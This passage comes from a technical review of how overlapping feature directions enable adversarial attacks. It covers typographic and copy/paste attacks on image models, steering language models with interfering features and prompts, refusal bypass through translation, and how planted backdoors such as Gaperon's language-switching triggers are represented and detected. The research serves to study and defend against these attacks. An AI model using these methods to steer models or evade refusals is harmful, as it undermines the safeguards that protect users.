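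A simple case shows why the position of the 5 matters. Suppose the directions for 3, 5 and 0 all have length one, and those for 3 and 0 lie at an angle θ on either side of the one for 5. If a drawing activates 3 and 0 with strength 1 each, the reading for 5 is 2cos θ, while the readings for 3 and 0 are each 1 + cos 2θ, or 2cos² θ. The reading for 5 is larger for any θ between 0 and 90°. If ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, θ is 36°, so the reading is 1.62 for 5 and 1.31 for each of the two digits actually in the drawing.

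Each feature in this network is a weighted sum of pixels followed by a ReLU, so its weights form a picture of what activates it most. Wilkinson and Anley first added the pictures for feature 3, which responds to zeros, and feature 32, which responds to threes. The combined picture moved h to (8.99, −3.41), in line with the features for 5. Four of those features (0, 7, 17 and 27) were active after the squeeze, and the squeezed branch classified the picture as a 5 with high confidence. The roomy branch did not strongly favour any digit, although 3 scored highest.

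They then drew a combined 3 and 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. It activated only feature 3 and two features for threes, 18 and 32. This time h was (1.38, −1.22), and the same four features for 5 became active after the squeeze. The squeezed branch again classified the image as 5, while the roomy branch favoured 3.

This demonstration is well controlled. The two branches use the same features and output layer, and none of the features for 5 was active before the compression, so the compression must have produced the 5. The exact pixel values don't seem to matter much, since the two inputs produced the same answer even though their values of h were about 20° apart and one was five times as far from the origin as the other.

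The demonstration is also very small. Wilkinson and Anley show two inputs for one combination of digits in one network, and they report no success rate. They expect such inputs to survive changes in lighting or viewing angle better than pixel noise does, but didn't test this. The attack is unusually easy in two dimensions, because ten digits arranged around a circle each lie between two others. In thousands of dimensions, a target will rarely lie between two unrelated features, so an attacker would have to combine many small overlaps.

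### What the attack needs from a larger model

Wilkinson and Anley list four conditions for the attack to work elsewhere:

1. The model represents features in superposition.
2. Unrelated features overlap enough for a manageable number of them to imitate the target.
3. The attacker can map the model's activations and find features that a person can interpret.
4. The attacker can put those features into one input so that they are active together in the same layer.

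They think large models meet the first condition, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are making the third easier to meet. Their evidence that image networks meet the first condition is weaker, because it consists of polysemantic neurons, which can occur without superposition.

They tested the second condition on toy autoencoders with up to about 1,000 hidden dimensions. For each feature, they found the other feature whose direction was furthest from orthogonal to it, then averaged how far these pairs were from orthogonal. The average fell to about 8° as the models grew, then rose to about 12° somewhere between 256 and 512 dimensions. They have no good explanation for the rise, though the larger models may have needed more training. Two directions 12° from orthogonal have a cosine similarity of 0.21, so five features that each overlapped this much with a target could together imitate it.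 However, the average covers only each feature's most overlapping neighbour, and the attack needs several.

### The estimate for Gemma 2

Wilkinson and Anley therefore studied Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on its activations. They calculated the cosine between every pair of directions in one SAE with about 65,000 dictionary directions. On average, a direction had a cosine of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with its 27th closest. For a target direction with these average values, any four of its 27 closest neighbours, each active with strength 1, would together add at least 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as if the target itself were present. An attacker could choose from 17,550 such combinations.

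However, many of these neighbours are probably related to the target. Using "grenade", "detonator" and "explosion" to activate "bomb" would not disguise the target. Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge that they don't know how much of the overlap comes from related meanings and how much from crowding.

A rough calculation suggests that crowding explains little of the similarity between feature directions. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 dimensions per layer, so the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or 0.021. Among 65,000 random directions, the closest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.09 and the 27th closest about 0.07. The measured cosines are several times larger. Random crowding could produce them only if the directions occupied just a hundred or so dimensions. More likely, the directions are close because their meanings are related, or because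 the SAE split single features into several near-copies.

If unrelated features overlap only as much as random directions do, the attacker would need about 13 of them instead of four, all at full strength. This SAE has about 20 features active at a time, so the attacker would have to choose most of what the model represents at that point. That may be possible, but it is much harder than the four-feature estimate implies.

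The formula behind the attack can also overstate the effect, because it adds up the absolute values of the contributions from other features. Contributions of 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 count as 1 when their real sum is zero. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by choosing features with positive overlaps, as the Gemma estimate does. But a real sentence or picture also activates features the attacker didn't choose, and some of those will cancel part of the effect. The paper's appendix uses the signed sum, which averages zero for random directions and has a typical size of √(n/D) for n active features in D dimensions. For 20 features in 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.09.

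The estimate also compares only the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations. An SAE detects features with separate weights, the matrix U in the earlier formula, and a threshold. Training can adjust both to discount a feature's usual neighbours, so a total overlap of 1 wouldn't necessarily activate the target. The model's later layers can learn to discount those neighbours in the same way.

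The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet in a language model. The digit network combines the whole image into one vector, so any two features in the drawing can interfere. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, and features on different tokens interfere only if the attention mechanism brings them to the same position. Wilkinson and Anley point out that there is no obvious reason why attention would gather an unusual combination of unrelated features, and they leave attacks on large models to future work.

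### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

Large image classifiers sometimes make mistakes that look like the 3 and the 0. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for ordinary objects that change a classifier's answer when pasted into a photograph. They call these copy/paste attacks.

Researchers attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used an image generator to create patches that made the network classify pictures of bees as flies, adjusting the generator's internal activations instead of individual pixels. The resulting patches contained shapes that a person could describe. The patches for bees and flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as a bee with 55 percent confidence, but it classified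 the altered picture as a fly with 97 percent confidence.

A patch's effect depends on the rest of the picture. Patches optimised to make the network label traffic lights as flies looked different from those that made it label bees as flies. Pasting in a small picture of the target is not enough. When Casper and colleagues used resized photographs of randomly chosen target classes as patches, the network's average confidence in the target was only about 0.2 percent.

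Casper and colleagues attribute the mistake to a spurious association the network learned between coloured circles and flies. Overlapping directions could also explain it, if adding the feature for a traffic light to those for a bee moved the activations towards "fly". The researchers didn't measure any directions or check whether the training photographs of flies contained coloured circles. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions for 1,000 classes, so the class directions there don't have to overlap, but feature directions in earlier layers may still overlap. Changing the training photographs and the layer widths separately, as in the tests discussed earlier, would help distinguish the two explanations.

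The examples also show the attack's strongest results. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches, and they display the six images out of 50 on which the target's confidence rose most. They call this part of their work a proof of concept, and it doesn't measure how often a pasted object fools the network.

### Written labels

An attacker may be able to fool CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using only handwritten text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many neurons in CLIP like the spider unit mentioned earlier, which responds to both pictures of spiders and the word "spider". OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog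 as a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed. They printed a word or symbol in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then classified the altered photographs with a linear probe on CLIP's activations.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
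| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack tested succeeded 97 percent of the time. Adding the word "pizza" to an image of a chihuahua changed CLIP's top answer from "Chihuahua" (17.5 percent) to "pizza" (83.7 percent).

CLIP represents a written word and the thing it names as one concept. Training on captions should produce this overlap, since the caption of a photograph often repeats the words on a sign or package in it. The mistake comes later, when the classifier treats the written word as evidence that the object is present. A wider layer would create no pressure in training to separate the word from the object.

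Some of the neurons might also allow a test of crowding. Goh and colleagues judged 18 percent of a sample of 50 neurons to be polysemantic, and the neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to both necklaces and waste containers. If unrelated concepts on one neuron could trigger each other, writing "trash" on a picture should also raise the score for "necklace", but Goh and colleagues don't report whether it does.

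Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how written words reach CLIP's final answer. They trained linear probes on the vector that summarises the image at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, after a few attention heads that focus on text. Removing at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on images with written labels by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary images by less than 1 point.

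This shows that the word reaches the summary through a fairly separate route. It doesn't rule out interference afterwards, because blocking the word would stop the attack either way. But CLIP usually labels the image as the thing the word names, and a concept shared by the word and the thing explains this more easily than a chance overlap between unrelated directions.

### Do newer models still fall for written labels?

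Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed hundreds of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them, producing 1,162 images. For comparison, they covered the writing in a second copy of each image. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-like models, the writing reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table gives results for one of these models and for several later models that can answer questions about images.

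| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two LLaVA models receive their images through the CLIP model in the first row. The larger one was still right 85 percent of the time, so the written word can't have erased the object from what CLIP passes on. The vulnerability must depend partly on how later layers use the information about the word and the object.

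Training data also made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of one CLIP architecture, ViT-B/16, trained on different datasets. The versions' accuracy on the labelled images ranged from 68 to 92 percent. Layer width can't explain this range because it is the same in all ten. Some of the more accurate versions may just be worse at reading the labels.

Simple labels are now a weak test of newer models. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) report that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99 percent of the sticky-note questions correctly, but only 55 percent when another model had written misleading text to suit each image. Three smaller open models scored between 4.5 and 17 percent on those same images.

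Lu and colleagues also tested whether the text's appearance or its meaning causes these errors. On 600 attacked images and questions, two of the open models averaged 57 percent accuracy. Blurring, rotating or otherwise altering the look of the text raised accuracy only to 65 percent. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 87 percent, close to the 89 percent on the original images. Replacement words mattered mainly when they were relevant to the question. Errors caused by an arbitrary overlap between directions wouldn't depend on relevance, so the models seem to be treating the text as evidence for an answer.

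Recent models can also miss text that people can read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with two overlaid phrases, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both phrases correctly in 96 percent of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined phrase but got the shaded one right at most 1 percent of the time, even when prompted to look for it. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, every model read the shaded phrase in more than 93 percent of them. The researchers suggest that sharp edges dominate what the models read when both kinds of detail are present.

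## Can unrelated text steer a language model through shared directions?

The security researchers who drew a 3 and a 0 to make a network detect a 5 used a network that compressed its features into two dimensions. They left language models to future work. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If a word unrelated to bombs makes "bomb" more likely, that may be interference, and someone could use it to steer the model with text that looks harmless. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched two small models for such cases and then tried to exploit them in models up to a thousand times larger.

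### Pairs that overlap but differ in meaning

The two small models were Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, which have public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for all the main parts of every layer. Each SAE has 32,768 dictionary directions. For any two features in a layer, Gong and colleagues calculated the cosine between the features' directions, which they call the interference scale. They also scored how similar the features are in meaning by having GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the texts that activate it most, then comparing the descriptions using a text-embedding model.

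The researchers grouped features with similar descriptions and paired each target only with features from other groups. They also repeated the experiments with stricter and looser groupings. Most pairs hardly overlapped. In one Pythia layer, 85.5 percent had a cosine similarity below 0.1. The researchers sorted the pairs into five bands by cosine similarity, with the highest band starting at 0.4.

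To measure an effect, they collected the set T of tokens that activate the target feature to at least 80 percent of its maximum. They then calculated

c = Σₜ p(t) · max_{s∈T} cos(eₜ, eₛ)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, and eₜ is that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The score c is high when the model gives high probability to tokens that resemble those in T. The main measure is the relative change in c after an intervention. A second measure is the total probability of the tokens in T.

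The test sentences already lead towards the target. For example, one test sentence for "London" is "After a long flight, we finally arrived in". An intervention therefore only has to strengthen the model's existing tendency to predict the target.

The first measure, c, can also be misleading, because words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. In one published example, the target is expressions of sadness and the sentence is "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". The intervention made "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" more likely and "bad" and "guilty" less likely. The predictions shifted towards happiness, but c may still have risen.

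### Steering along an overlapping direction

In the first intervention, the researchers added αvⱼ, a multiple of the interfering feature's direction, to the model's activations. By the readout formula, this changes the reading on the target feature i by α(vᵢ · vⱼ). If the cosine is 0.4 and α is 10, the target's reading rises by 4, the same as if they had steered along the target's own direction with a strength of 4. The rest of the added vector, about 9.2 long, is orthogonal to the target's direction.

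The probabilities shifted towards the target, and shifted further when the two directions overlapped more. This held after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning. The effect was roughly a hundred times weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. The gap narrowed to about tenfold when they left out targets whose own directions had little effect on the output.

The size of the shift calls for some caution because the researchers tried strengths from −20 to 20 for each sentence and kept the best result. With both signs allowed, even a random direction will usually appear to help, so the results are informative mainly when compared between bands or with the random baseline. Those comparisons support the claim that overlap between SAE directions affects what the model predicts. But this is unsurprising given the algebra, and ordinary text may never activate the interfering feature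 as strongly as the experiment did.

### Token gradients and Fort's attack

In the second intervention, the researchers gave the model a text that activates the interfering feature, calculated a gradient for the token that activates it most, and used that gradient as the steering vector. The paper's main text and appendix define this gradient differently. Steering with this vector worked about ten times better than steering along SAE directions.

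However, the effect of the strongest intervention hardly depended on how much the two features overlapped. Vectors made from the target feature's own tokens worked less well than vectors made from the interfering feature's tokens. If the overlap caused the effect, the target's own vectors should have worked best. Gong and colleagues suggest that token gradients aren't tied to the SAE's directions, which are somewhat arbitrary. That may be right, but then this intervention is poor evidence for interference between those features.

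An earlier experiment had already shown how much an attacker can do with direct access to activations. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added vectors to the activations of the first few tokens in a text and optimised them until the model produced a random sequence of his choice. The longest sequence he could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of tokens a whose activations he controlled:

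t_max = κa

In Pythia-70M, κ was 24, so one token's activations could determine the next 24 tokens. κ was 128 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 105 in one with 2.8 billion.

Fort explains this by counting dimensions, not by appealing to polysemantic neurons. A Pythia-70M activation vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes only 16 bits. An attacker who can change the activations therefore controls far more bits than it takes to specify an output token. An attacker limited to text lacks this advantage. Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, which makes the text attack roughly 200 times weaker. Shared directions might still be part of how his vectors work, but being able to steer a model through its activations is not in itself evidence of them.

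### Neurons tied to hundreds of features

The third intervention multiplied the activation of a single neuron by a number between 0 and 20. Gong and colleagues counted how many groups of related features were strongly connected to each neuron. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons had only one or two groups, but a few had over 500.

Neurons with more connections generally had larger effects on the output. Amplifying neurons with more than 500 connections (multiplying their activations by 20) had a very strong effect, but masking them (multiplying by 0) had less effect than masking neurons with fewer connections. Some difference between amplification and masking is expected, because amplification changes an activation 19 times as much. That doesn't explain why masking these neurons had less effect than masking others. The experiment also provides little evidence about superposition,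 since polysemantic neurons can occur without it.

### Prompts and the claim of transfer

In the remaining intervention, which uses only text, the researchers put short snippets that activate an interfering feature in front of the test sentence. For example, putting "(placement from placement)" before "In the next weekend we will go to" made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slightly more likely to continue with "Paris". In the two small models, the shift again grew with interference, but it was weaker than when the researchers changed activations directly. They trimmed or padded the snippets to strengthen the effect and recorded the strongest result.

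They then tested whether overlaps found in the small models could steer larger ones. The abstract says that this works "without access to model internals", but that is true only of the prompts. Steering with token gradients requires access, as they acknowledge in the discussion, because it involves calculating gradients inside the larger model and adding vectors to its activations. The feature and neuron interventions also require access.

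With that access, token gradients put more relevant words among the ten most likely predictions over 95 percent of the time for places, names and emotions. The researchers tuned the steering strength to achieve this and give no comparable rate for random vectors. Even at a quarter of their original strength, 149 of 174 vectors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. The average loss was 2.8 percentage points from a baseline of 77.2 percent.

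To build the prompts, the researchers pooled the words that strongly activate interfering features in the small models and inserted them before sentences that call for a particular kind of word, such as a place or a number. An insertion succeeded if it raised words of that kind into the model's top 30 predictions. For places, high-interference words succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 18.2 percent for random words. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 28.2 and 24.5 percent. The table shows the advantage of high-interference words over random ones in percentage points, calculated from the published success rates.

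| Target | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | +1.9 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Number | +0.9 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| Person | −3.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animal | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotion | +5.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colour | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
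| Time | +4.0 | +10.1 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

In the three larger models, high-interference words did better than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the gain was statistically significant in 15. Something seems to transfer, but the average gain is only 1.5 points. In 6 of the 24 comparisons, low-interference words did better than high-interference ones.

In the first two columns, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, high-interference words did worse than random ones in seven of 16 comparisons. The researchers measured the overlaps in these two models, so interference should be easiest to see there. This makes it doubtful that overlap produces the gains in the larger models.

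The sets of words also overlapped. For places in Pythia-70M, 10,185 tokens activated a high-interference feature, but 9,535 of them also activated a feature with less interference. The researchers removed the shared tokens from both sets, which left only 650 high-interference tokens. Removing them could have hidden a real effect, or the remaining tokens could be an unusual group whose effect has another cause.

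### Are the pairs really unrelated?

In one of the paper's examples, a feature for certain surnames steers Pythia-70M towards place names. Surnames and place names are different topics, but both are capitalised and often appear in similar positions in a sentence. After one name, a model may reasonably give another name a higher probability. If so, the steering would work in any model that has learned English, whether or not its directions overlap by accident.

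Gong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to check for hidden links in 459,229 pairs that overlapped strongly in activation space but had very different descriptions. GPT-5-mini flagged 26.8 percent of the pairs as plausibly related, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged 9.5 percent. Together they flagged 27.7 percent, but they agreed on a link in only about 8.6 percent.

In a second test, GPT-5-mini had to pick the more closely related of two feature pairs. The pairs had equally similar descriptions, but one had high interference and the other low. It picked the high-interference pair 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Overlapping features are therefore somewhat more related than their descriptions suggest, and the semantic filter misses some of that relation.

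Some of the linked pairs share only a spelling, such as playing cards and an economist named Card. Ait Hou and Hwa traced much of the measured overlap to shared word forms. They also found a GPT-2 feature whose automatic description was about adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale, but the feature responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5 percent of inputs. Gong and colleagues rely on the same kind of description to decide that two features are unrelated. Descriptions from a second model gave similar results in one layer, but two models given the same examples can make the same mistake.

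Many of the pairs may still be unrelated. Neither judge could connect New Guinea with file compression, for example. A better test would measure whether overlap still predicts the shift when the inserted words are matched for capitalisation, part of speech and how often they occur near the target in ordinary text.

### Side effects and errors in later studies

Later work has mostly examined how overlap affects a model's own behaviour when there is no attacker. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models, counted how many features in a later layer changed, and tried to predict that count from the geometry of each feature's SAE directions, including how crowded its neighbourhood was. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.51 in GPT-2-Small and 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B,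 but only 0.09 in Pythia-70M, the model in which Gong and colleagues found the stronger feature-steering effect. The two studies used different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but crowding isn't a reliable predictor of steering side effects in every model.

The spillover can also be very small. *SAE++* (2026) steers models that describe images. In 0.3 to 0.5 percent of cases, adding or suppressing one concept changed whether an unrelated concept appeared in the caption, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for random steering. The 20 unrelated concepts were already rare and were not chosen for their overlap with the steered one, so a deliberate attack might have a larger effect.

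Overlap may matter more when a model needs both concepts at once. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two-part questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, where the model could answer each part separately. Before asking the combined question, they measured overlap using the angle between the activations for the two parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.86 across groups of questions. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns. Overlap between a fact and a language also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. These results are the most convincing evidence that overlap matters for ordinary text, but they are correlations, and questions whose parts resemble each other may be difficult for other reasons.

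A prompt's language might interfere with safety in a similar way. Models sometimes refuse a harmful request in English but answer a translation of it. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) treats refusal as a linear readout u whose score has to exceed a threshold. If translation adds a vector Δh to the activations, the refusal score changes by u · Δh, so a change of language can lower the score even when the meaning stays the same.

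They also distinguish a badly chosen readout from a safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the language directions. A new readout can fix the first problem but not the second. In intermediate cases, a perfect readout exists but would amplify noise too much to be useful. The one real model they tested, a multilingual text encoder, was an intermediate case. Their other tests used synthetic data, so they haven't shown that these problems explain refusals in a deployed chatbot.

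### Larger and newer models

The largest model in any of these experiments is Llama-3.1-70B, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. Wider layers could leave less interference to exploit. In a toy model in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the average overlap fell from 0.33 to between 0.05 and 0.07 when the bottleneck widened from 5 to 20 dimensions. But a larger model may also represent more features, and the gains from high-interference prompts were biggest in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 2.4 points on average. Three models from two families are too few to show a trend.

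None of these studies shows that unrelated text can make a frontier model give a false answer, drop a refusal or take a different action because of shared directions. Gong and colleagues measured only the next token, in sentences chosen to invite the target. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in deep networks. A test on a frontier model would have to compare whole answers after high-interference, low-interference and random text, with the wording matched as closely as possible. Gong and colleagues published their code but withheld their catalogue of shared directions to make misuse harder, so anyone running that test would first have to find them again.

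## Do backdoors use directions that the network already had?

Unlike the attackers described so far, someone who plants a backdoor can change the network's feature directions. The backdoored network might represent the trigger with a new direction that has its own route to the output, or it might connect the trigger to features it also uses for ordinary inputs.

### How training connects a trigger to a behaviour

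Training on a mix of ordinary examples and poisoned ones, which contain the trigger and the attacker's label, reduces two errors at once:

L = L_clean + λ L_trigger

Here L_clean is the error on ordinary examples, L_trigger is the error on the poisoned ones, and λ is the weight of L_trigger relative to L_clean.

Suppose the trigger adds a unit vector u to a layer's activations. If the attacker's target class has the readout vector w_t, its score rises by w_t · u. Training can increase this product by turning u towards w_t, so that the trigger acts like ordinary evidence for the target. It can also leave u in a direction that ordinary inputs barely use and add a multiple of u to w_t, which gives the trigger a separate pathway. Tests on clean and triggered inputs can't distinguish the two solutions.

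Even if a backdoor has a separate pathway, inputs without the trigger might activate it, because ordinary features can interfere with the reading along the trigger direction u. For example, if the backdoor activates at a reading of 1, four features that each have a strength of 3 and a cosine of 0.1 with u can activate it together, because each adds 0.3, for a total of 1.2. This can't happen if u is orthogonal to every ordinary feature direction, but no such u exists when those directions already span the layer's whole activation space.

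### Evidence for a separate pathway

In trigger inversion, a defender tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger by searching for a change that makes the network give one label to almost any input. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) based such a method on the idea that a trigger's activations are separate from the rest. They tested this idea on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a small coloured patch as the trigger. They split the activations of the last convolutional layer into a compromised part, along the direction that the trigger changes most, and a benign part that responds to the ordinary contents of the image. When they combined the compromised part from triggered images with benign parts from 100 random clean images, the network still gave the attacker's label 95.32 percent of the time.

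The compromised part is therefore enough to determine the answer, at least for this network and this trigger. This result is weaker evidence that the trigger has its own direction. If the trigger instead strongly activated the network's existing feature for the target class, replacing the other activations probably wouldn't change the answer either. Measuring the compromised part in ordinary images of the target class would help to tell these two cases apart.

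Other defences rely on the same separation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that BTI-DBF, a leading defence of this kind, could miss BadNets, the original patch attack. They attribute this to how little BadNets' backdoor features differ from benign ones. But BTI-DBF learns a mask that divides a layer's features into benign and backdoor ones, and they also found that nothing stops the mask from counting all of them as benign. A penalty on the mask's size fixed the problem, so the original failure is poor evidence that BadNets shares directions with ordinary features.

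### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* that trigger and benign features are entangled, meaning that a network uses both to classify a triggered image. They studied attackers who control only part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a small patch and a faint image blended over the whole picture were about equally effective triggers when the attacker could alter any of the training images. When the attacker could alter fewer images or classes, the blended trigger lost much more of its effect than the patch did. They attribute this to the blended trigger's closer resemblance to ordinary image content.

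The attack's success also depended on which images the attacker altered. For the same number of poisoned images, the attack worked best when they came from all classes, less well when they came from a single class other than the target, and worst when they came from the target class. The researchers' explanation is that the ordinary content of target-class images already predicts the label, so training puts less weight on the trigger. Suppressing the ordinary features in the poisoned images made the attacks more effective, which supports this explanation.

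Networks seem to learn some triggers in combination with ordinary content. This doesn't require the trigger and the content to have overlapping directions, because a later layer can combine two orthogonal features and respond fully only when both are present.

### A trigger that changes the language

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. Three Latin words make a model continue English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. Here, 1B and 8B refer to the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

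Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. They ran a model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this without triggers, using the difference between a French or German text and an English one. Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

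The heads that stand out most clearly in both French lists for the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, near the end of its 32 layers. A model that is about to write French has to make French words more likely, whatever caused the switch, so some sharing near the output is almost inevitable and is less informative than sharing in earlier layers would be.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through those layers. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at its last token. The signal then stays in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The last layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, converts the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63 percent of the trigger's effect.

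In many of the middle and late layers, linear probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered activations at one position as English. Yet disrupting that position at any layer stopped the model from switching to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal to switch travels in directions orthogonal to the model's normal French direction.

Their measurements make it hard to establish that the backdoor signal is orthogonal to a French direction. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes are worst at detecting the signal, they found no stable French direction. They also trained each probe on only 30 pairs of sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions would separate the two languages perfectly. The probes may also detect the language of the text so far. When the model has just read the trigger, that text contains no French, so "English" would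 be a reasonable answer. The signal clearly differs from the activations for French text, but its overlap with other features is unknown.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split the same signal into smaller parts. They compared English prompts ending in a trigger with translation requests and ordinary pretraining documents. They scored each SAE feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

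They then tested in two ways whether a feature controls the behaviour. For ablation, they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the highest-scoring features, and measured how much less often the model switched language on triggered prompts. They counted a result only if the model still switched at least half the time when using the reconstruction with no features zeroed. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched language.

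The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, from SAEs trained on data with extra trigger examples. Figures in the same row may come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Activations studied | F1 | Language switches when steered | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
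| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sets of activations contain nearly perfect detectors of the trigger, but only the detectors in the residual stream give much control. This may be because, in the path that Kulumba and colleagues traced, earlier heads have already added the trigger's signal to the residual stream by layer 15. That layer's attention output may carry a copy of the signal that identifies the trigger perfectly, but deleting the copy leaves the original in the residual stream.

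A feature can also reflect an output that earlier computation has already determined. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19 percent of its activations. It mostly promoted common French words. Steering with it produced French at most 3 percent of the time, and ablating it along with the other selected features slightly raised the French rate, from 71 to 77 percent.

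Antoun and colleagues therefore distinguish detectors, which respond to the trigger, from routing features, which carry its effect forward, and readout features, which track the language the model has chosen. The readout features are the clearest case of the backdoor using something the model already has. The detectors are harder to interpret. In the SAE that gave the best French results, the same feature was the best detector for both the French and the German triggers, so it can't represent either language. It may respond to something as simple as Latin words after an English text. The controls don't rule this out, because they did not include fake Latin triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used.

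The German results also suggest that the direction that best detects the trigger is different from the one that produces German. Features selected for detecting the German trigger almost never made the 8B model write German, which Antoun and colleagues attribute to the small amount of German in its training data. However, in an SAE trained without any trigger examples, one feature produced German on 93 percent of clean prompts, so a single direction can produce German.

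### Features that recur across backdoors

Gaperon had its backdoors from the start, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, added backdoors to existing models, mostly by fine-tuning, and looked for features that change in the same way each time. They gave the same triggered prompts to the original and the backdoored model and calculated the average shift of each SAE feature i:

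Δᵢ = E[zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(original)]

Here z is the feature's activation. For each backdoor, they kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction.

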